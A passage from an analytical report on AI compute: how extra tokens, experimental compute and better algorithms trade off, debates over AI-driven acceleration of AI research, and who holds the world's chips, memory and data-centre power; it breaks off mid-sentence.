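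Returns look better when measured by the length of the tasks a model can finish. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, the best models could finish two-hour tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens each, and 14-hour tasks with 50 million. Twenty times as many tokens let them finish tasks seven times as long, or about 57% longer for each doubling. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. These tasks suit extra compute because an agent can see whether its attack has worked.

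### What $10,000 buys

In July 2026 METR compared AI agents with people, using dollars instead of tokens as the measure. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. In two years contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

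METR then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on tokens and experiments, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries enough variants will find some that ran faster only by luck. This is another example of the imperfect checker problem. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

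METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal gains the *expenditure horizon*. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. At $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8 must have gained about 1.3% from its first $3,300, so the remaining $6,700 or so bought only about 0.2% more. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once an agent has found the easy ones, running it again mostly turns up the same things.

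The dollar figures are rough. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if 1% costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went to experiments, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. The flattening is better evidence than the exact horizons, because cheaper experiments would move the whole curve to a lower price without making it much steeper at the end.

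### Whether progress came from costlier runs

If recent models do better mainly because companies spend more on each task, progress could stall if that spending stops growing. Toby Ord argued from METR's earlier data that the hourly cost of the best AI systems was rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagreed in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*.

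A later analysis on Redwood's blog compared the cost of successful runs with what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks that a model completes about half the time, current models typically cost around 3% as much as a person, and that share had not risen across successive models. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost at most 1/32 of the human price, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

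The two sides disagree mainly about how to calculate an hourly cost. Ord took the budget at which a model's results stop improving and divided it by the length of task the model completes half the time. But that budget has to cover the longest tasks the model ever completes. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it solved a task of one to two hours, yet by Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 to reach that length.

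Redwood's measure is the better guide to whether people can afford the models, although 3% is probably too low for a typical task, because models tend to succeed on the cheap ones. Progress still came with extra compute, and spending per task rose steeply, roughly in step with the value of the work. If the ratio of model cost to human cost stays constant, a task that takes a person eight times as long also costs about eight times as much to do with a model.

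### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers prompted around 950 agents, which searched for 21 hours. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time employment.

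*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how AI agents searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). In one of the most promising, the enzyme's gene sits beside a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now used in gene editing, as an unusual repeat of this kind.

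A search like this can be split among agents almost as well as a search for a cipher key, but there is no quick way to test whether it has succeeded. Although an agent can notice a strange repeat in seconds, finding out what the enzyme does takes laboratory work. Its function was still unknown in early October.

People dispute how much of the credit belongs to the agents (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes them as working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the team there had been sharing its unpublished work with Claude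 and that the new finding matched it. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as the target, so both sides can agree that people gave some direction. Any further hints affect how much of the result can be credited to computation, because an expert who points to the right family of enzymes may raise the chance of success more than another thousand agents would. Separating the two effects would require repeating the search with fewer agents or less guidance.

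### Weaker models with larger budgets

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more computation to answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, argued for using more computation at inference instead of a bigger model. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* reports that Llama models with one and three billion parameters beat versions with eight and 70 billion on a set of mathematics problems when given enough computation at inference.

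By the repeated-attempts formula, a weaker model can match a stronger one in a practical number of attempts only if its chance of success on each attempt is not too small. If the stronger model solves a task half the time and the weaker one 5% of the time, the weaker model needs 14 checked attempts to match it. If the weaker model's chance is one in a million, it needs about 690,000. On the hardest questions Snell's team tried, no method of using more computation helped much.

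Ruiloba Portilla measured the trade-off between training compute and tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the best models with about 10^24 FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,000 needed by the best models with ten times the training. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures imply about 1.2.) The difference in compute used on those tokens is smaller, because a model with less training usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token.

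Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose the smaller model has 30 billion parameters and the larger one 100 billion, and that each uses the number of tokens above per question. The smaller model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP less to train but uses about 7 × 10^16 FLOP more on every question, so it uses less computation in total only for the first 120 million questions or so. That would suit a laboratory with one hard problem, but a company with a popular chatbot would soon use more computation on questions than it had saved in training.

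The exchange also has limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training did better with the same number of tokens. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger one gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models outperformed older ones mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Using fewer tokens contributed less consistently.

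An advantage in spending also fades quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At the 73-fold rate, a rival with a thousandth of the budget could buy the same score about 19 months later, if someone sells the cheaper model.

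## How computing power and better algorithms depend on each other

A given AI result gets cheaper partly because chips get cheaper and partly because people find better algorithms. Finding those algorithms also takes computation, because researchers have to train models to learn which of their ideas help. The computation used for these tests is called *experimental compute*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

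An agent with few computers may therefore have trouble finding the algorithms that would make up for the shortage. How hard this is depends on whether good researchers can find them without running experiments.

### Research with two inputs

Suppose a laboratory has L units of research labour, from people or AI systems, and K units of experimental compute. A formula economists often use for the amount of research R that it gets done, here with equal weight on the two inputs, is

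R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a researcher who thinks for longer can design a cleaner test or drop a bad idea without testing it. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and new ideas pile up untested. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of LK.

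The table shows how much more research a laboratory does when its labour grows and its compute stays fixed. The last column gives the labour it needs to match a rival with ten times its compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Labour needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the research | 30 times | 266 times | 2.8 times the rival's |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times | 10 times the rival's |
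| 0.5 | 1.8 times | just under 2 times | just under 2 times | no amount is enough |

In the bottom row, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute can do at most a fifth as much research, however many people it hires.

The same calculation applies to a company with plenty of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems can do expert research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research 266, 32 or only 2 times as fast, depending on σ. Even these figures do not account for the chips that AI researchers would use, which could otherwise run experiments.

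### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Here σ is the percentage change in a firm's ratio of compute to staff when their relative prices change by 1%. Their estimate of 2.58 would make compute and labour good substitutes, because it is above 1.

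But an experiment may need more compute as models grow, because a trick that works on a small network can fail on a large one. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its best models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

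Both answers came from the same 27 observations, one per firm per year. Firms spent a growing share of their money on compute. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so this shift looks like firms replacing people with a cheaper input. But the cost of an experiment near the frontier was rising faster than wages, so the shift also looks like firms paying more for something they could not do without.

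Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute in every firm and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went into experiments that year implies that research compute was nine times training compute. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong. The higher value also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

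If AI is improving itself with fixed compute and σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. Progress could then accelerate into an intelligence explosion only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could have caused one too. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a frontier experiment and for the frontier model by the same factor, so they do not relieve a shortage of frontier experiments. Learning more from small experiments would help. If results at a thousandth of the frontier's scale carried over reliably, the same chips could run 1,000 times as many tests. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and might get better at it, but they may learn little from small tests about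 what works as the frontier moves further away.

Data on past spending may never settle this question. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) calls for experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

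### The argument over Anthropic's acceleration

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

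Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

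If researchers need compute to test their ideas, AI must have sped them up by much more than a factor of two to have doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that part of this progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the total requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, because the faster pace has used up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

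Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about compute. Tadepalli's model makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

When AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas worth testing, so each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable. Anthropic would then have a strong incentive to increase its experimental compute K times as well. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experimental compute.

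The exponents are Ryan Greenblatt's judgement, given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He also considers 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, somewhat plausible. If researchers worked four times as fast with fixed compute, algorithmic research would speed up 2.15-fold with his central exponents, and 1.5-fold or 2.6-fold with the alternatives.

A company can expand its experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's account. But that account requires experimental compute to have risen above its earlier trend by about the same factor as AI sped up the researchers. Anthropic may have added much less than that, because extra chips either cost money or have to be diverted from training and serving customers. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but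 experimental compute rose only threefold above its earlier trend, AI's share of the acceleration would be 58% instead of 44%, using the same exponents.

Dividing the credit between AI and compute is also odd, since on Tadepalli's account the company added compute because AI had made it worth having. Without the AI, much of that compute would have gone elsewhere. The split still matters to anyone who wants to slow AI progress. If AI speeds up researchers tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold when compute keeps pace, but only 3.5-fold when it can't. Tadepalli therefore favours regulations that restrict research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's allocation. Testing Tadepalli's claim would take a series of such snapshots, going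 back to before the acceleration.

### When acceleration sustains itself

A speed-up can fade if each discovery makes the next one harder. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would instead keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in their model it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

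The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the published form of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third number about 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point of capability has to make research about 15% more productive.

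Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, so that models trained on the same chips gain 4.5 points. Because the return to research is 1, the laboratory now needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. If each point adds 15% to research effort, which is the threshold, the 4.5-point gain is just enough to double it. If each point adds 9%, the gain raises research effort by only about half, and progress slows.

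For recent years, the estimate is that engineers' productivity rises 9% with each point a model gains in score. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress has not been sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

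That conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, it would average about 19% per point over those eight. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff now report would put the average almost exactly at the threshold if it had taken the same 16 points, but it probably took more, since it comes from stronger internal models. On the other hand, the survey was about engineers, who are only one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold gain adds only about 5% per point to research as a whole.

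The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of almost ten. If efficiency has risen tenfold a year instead of threefold, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the 9% estimate is above it. If efficiency has risen only 1.5-fold a year, which is an estimate for small models, the threshold would be over 40%. Research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

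Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same uncertainty using a different model. In this model, an explosion requires AI to do more kinds of research task and also more work per chip. More work per chip is not enough by itself, because copies of a weak AI can't do tasks that are beyond it, just as no number of first-year students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Broader ability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations based on past trends. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out experimental compute and training compute as possible bottlenecks, so 49% is probably too high if either one limits progress.

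### Algorithms that need scale

All these estimates use a single number for efficiency, regardless of model size. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the historical gain came from methods that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a Transformer needs. Its benefits weren't obvious when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, but it became crucial as models grew. An agent without large computers could have invented the method and seen little reason to keep it.

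Cunningham and colleagues use two models to show how this dependence could limit self-improvement. In the usual model, capability is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit on the same chips. In an extreme alternative, capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

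They also suggest that the record might be misleading because companies were rapidly increasing their compute, so they looked for methods that would work well at the next scale and had little reason to look for others. An AI improving itself on a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods there are.

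Davidson accepts that scale-dependence makes a software-driven explosion less likely but argues that the effect is probably small. The argument concerns how people estimate r, the return to research, because in these models progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. In Davidson's made-up example, a company discovers mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The discovery makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If the company later increases its compute a thousandfold and credits the discovery with the full factor of four, it overstates the gain the discovery would have brought on fixed compute, and its estimate of r is too high.

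In the hypothetical comparison of 2025 and 2026 methods, efficiency rose 3.3-fold at the 2026 budget and 2.5-fold at the 2025 budget. Only the lower figure applies when compute is fixed, and using its growth rate instead of the higher one reduces r by about a quarter. But Davidson thinks companies compare their newest methods with fairly recent ones, perhaps every few months. Compute grows much less over a few months than over a year, so the correction would be smaller.

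How much a one-quarter reduction in r matters depends on its starting value. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Reducing r by a quarter would lower 1.9 to 1.4, still well above the level needed for an explosion, but it would lower 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would fade. Davidson is probably right that scale-dependence doesn't defeat the case for an explosion on its own, but it could determine whether one happens if r starts only slightly above 1.

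### Who gains when algorithms improve

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given result. The *performance effect* is that every developer gets a better result from the compute it already has, so the developer with the most compute goes beyond what anyone had reached before.

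Suppose a rich developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model and a poor one 10^24, and that a better algorithm makes both ten times as efficient. The poor developer can now match what used to take 10^25 FLOP. The rich one can match what would have taken 10^27, so it still has 100 times as much effective compute. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, if the poor developer's loss was 0.6 above the floor before the improvement, the rich one's was 0.3 above it. Afterward, the distances are about 0.42 and 0.21. The gap in loss has narrowed from 0.3 to about 0.21, but the rich developer's loss is still lower. If the new algorithm helps more at larger scale, the rich developer gains more than a factor of ten.

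This arithmetic assumes that both developers get the algorithm at the same time. A developer with more experimental compute will often find it first, and may keep it secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Downloadable models offer a test, because many of their makers have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, two Chinese companies that make such models. If efficiency triples every year and a company's own compute slightly more than triples, its effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A company with the same methods and a tenth of the leader's compute should therefore be about a year behind.

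The actual lag is shorter. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lag is less than a twofold difference.

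Better algorithms are one possible reason. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits from the leader's computation. Distillation spreads the access effect quickly, but it is a poor way to overtake the leader because it needs a stronger model to copy. The lag also leaves out unreleased models that the leading companies use internally, so public comparisons miss some of their advantage. Their spending on compute also covers serving far more customers, so some of the tenfold difference didn't go into training better models.

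### Magic's fiftyfold saving

A clearer case of algorithms replacing compute comes from Magic, a small company that builds coding models. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic reported matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading downloadable model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. A *base model* has been through pretraining only. Magic's run cost about half a million dollars. Magic compared the models' loss on text it had kept out of its own training data. It measured loss per byte instead of per token, which removes the distortion that arises when models split text into tokens differently.

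| Text used for the test | Compute saved against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 48 times | 47 times |
| Recent research papers | 45 times | 35 times |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 times | 15 times |

The saving is large in every row, though it varies. Some of it probably comes from specialising, because Magic trained for these subjects. The company wants to automate coding and AI research, and deliberately gave less weight to things like local news, sport and facts about notable people.

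Models with equal loss also differed in ability. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the half-million-dollar model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 65% for the finished DeepSeek model, which had presumably had far more of it. Magic then used the same recipe to pretrain a larger model with about ten times as much compute. That model solved 72% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved all of them.

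Magic's results show the effects of both better algorithms and more computing power. For half a million dollars, it trained a base model comparable to one that took DeepSeek about 10^25 FLOP, and with ten times the compute it trained a much better one. The larger run used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while outside estimates for the largest models of 2023 and 2024 go up to 10^26. A company with that much compute could scale up Magic's recipe about 60 times, if the recipe still worked at that scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their base models, so Magic could not compare its recipe with theirs, and they may already have one as good.

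Finding the recipe also took a lot of compute. Magic combined tens of changes to the network design, the optimiser, the training objective and the data. It tested each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, because many ideas that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. It also tried a run at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale run every few months. Excluding the smaller tests, the main runs for its four generations of models since late 2024 used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four-fifths of what DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. Anyone who obtained the finished recipe could skip nearly all of that and pay only for the half-million-dollar run. Magic has described the kinds of changes it made but not the specific changes.

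## How much computation exists, who holds it and what slows its growth

Only a few companies have the machines to scale up a recipe like Magic's by a factor of 60. Supercomputer centres publish test results for their machines, but AI companies rarely do, so outsiders estimate the size of these companies' computing fleets from satellite images, building permits and chip makers' financial accounts.

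### One unit for very different machines

The fastest public supercomputer is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers twice a year, lists it at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. LineShine took first place from the US government's El Capitan in June, and the top ten stayed the same in November. It uses conventional processors instead of graphics chips and draws about 42.2 megawatts, according to the Associated Press article *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026).

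The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts, 30 times as much as LineShine, and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips into *H100-equivalents*, or H100e, by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so Colossus 2 can do about 3 × 10^21, about 1,300 times LineShine's score.

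This exaggerates the gap, because the two figures count different arithmetic. TOP500 measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. AI models can use 8-bit numbers, which hold one or two. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, and AI chips gain even more than that. An H100 does about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate. At 64 bits, LineShine therefore matches about 33,000 H100s, and 1.475 million H100s would be about 45 times as fast as LineShine. El Capitan runs about nine times as fast on a version of the test that allows shorter numbers.

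Peak figures also overstate the speed that machines achieve in practice. LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak on the main test, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On another test, which requires fetching data from memory far more often, it scored only 1% of what it did on the main test, though this was still the highest score in the world.

Epoch AI estimated that AI chips with the computing power of about 16 million H100s (16 million H100 equivalents, or H100e) were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but chips take perhaps three months to go from sale to operation. The capacity sold each quarter has since grown at about 2.5 times a year. If the stock has grown at the same rate, about 37 million H100e were running in early December 2026. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang,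 2026) imply about 44 million as early as July, but they include sites still under construction. A fair round estimate is 40 million H100e, which could easily be off by 25%.

### Owners, users and a small laboratory

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, and that chips Google designed provided three-quarters of that share.

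Customs records show where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth, because it also counts smuggled chips and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The companies that train the best-known models often own few machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been using more. Together, the five used about 38% of the world's running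 AI chips. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see online. The four users of Colossus 2 include Anthropic, a competitor of the site's owner.

Google's fleet is a quarter of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, or 4 million. The table shows how long others would need for a job that would take Google's whole fleet one day, assuming the job divides perfectly among the chips.

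| Machines | H100e | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with 100 H100s | 100 | 110 years |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, China | about 100,000 | 39 days |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 2.7 days |
| Everything OpenAI used, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 2.3 days |
| Google's fleet, end of 2025 | about 4 million | 1 day |
| All AI chips running, December 2026 | about 37 million | 2.6 hours |

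The laboratory could finish in less than 110 years by replacing its chips. The computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, and if the laboratory's speed kept doubling at that rate, it would finish in about 12 years. It could also try to rent the 96 million H100-hours the job takes, which would cost around $190 million at $2 an hour.

### Chips and memory

TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It prints the circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. It then packages each processor with stacks of very fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps allows, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand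 and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

Processors were less scarce than advanced packaging and fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. An AI company could in principle get many more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Other buyers used so little packaging and fast memory that outbidding them would add little, so suppliers had to build new capacity or convert old production lines.

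Because memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to the fast kind, the shortage spread to everyone else who buys memory. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. It expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

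The supply of chips now limits how fast computing power can grow. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reached that conclusion in May and warned that rising prices could push researchers out of the market. A packaging line can be ready in a year or two, but a new chip or memory factory typically takes two to four years to reach full production. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027, a sign that memory will probably stay scarce for at least another year.

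Output is still rising fast despite the shortage, but buyers want the stock of computing power to grow faster than supply limits allow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. A single supplier can expand quickly. The chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

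### Power and building time

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. These estimates can change quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, and the estimate rose by 300 megawatts within weeks. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

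Builders have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Connecting such a site to the grid can take longer, so some companies generate their own electricity with gas turbines. But in November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips sitting in stock because it lacked buildings with the power to run them. Power shortages like this affect particular sites and companies, whereas the chip shortage limits the whole industry. A company with chips but no power can lease a finished building, rent the chips out, or build somewhere else within about two years.

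Few countries have many such places. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid but 90% of Britain's.

### Keeping a training run in step

A company with a million chips still has to make them work on one model. During training, the chips process a batch of text, combine what they have learned into one update, and only then start the next batch. A run on D tokens with B tokens in each batch therefore needs D/B updates, one after another. If the run has to finish in T seconds, each update can take at most

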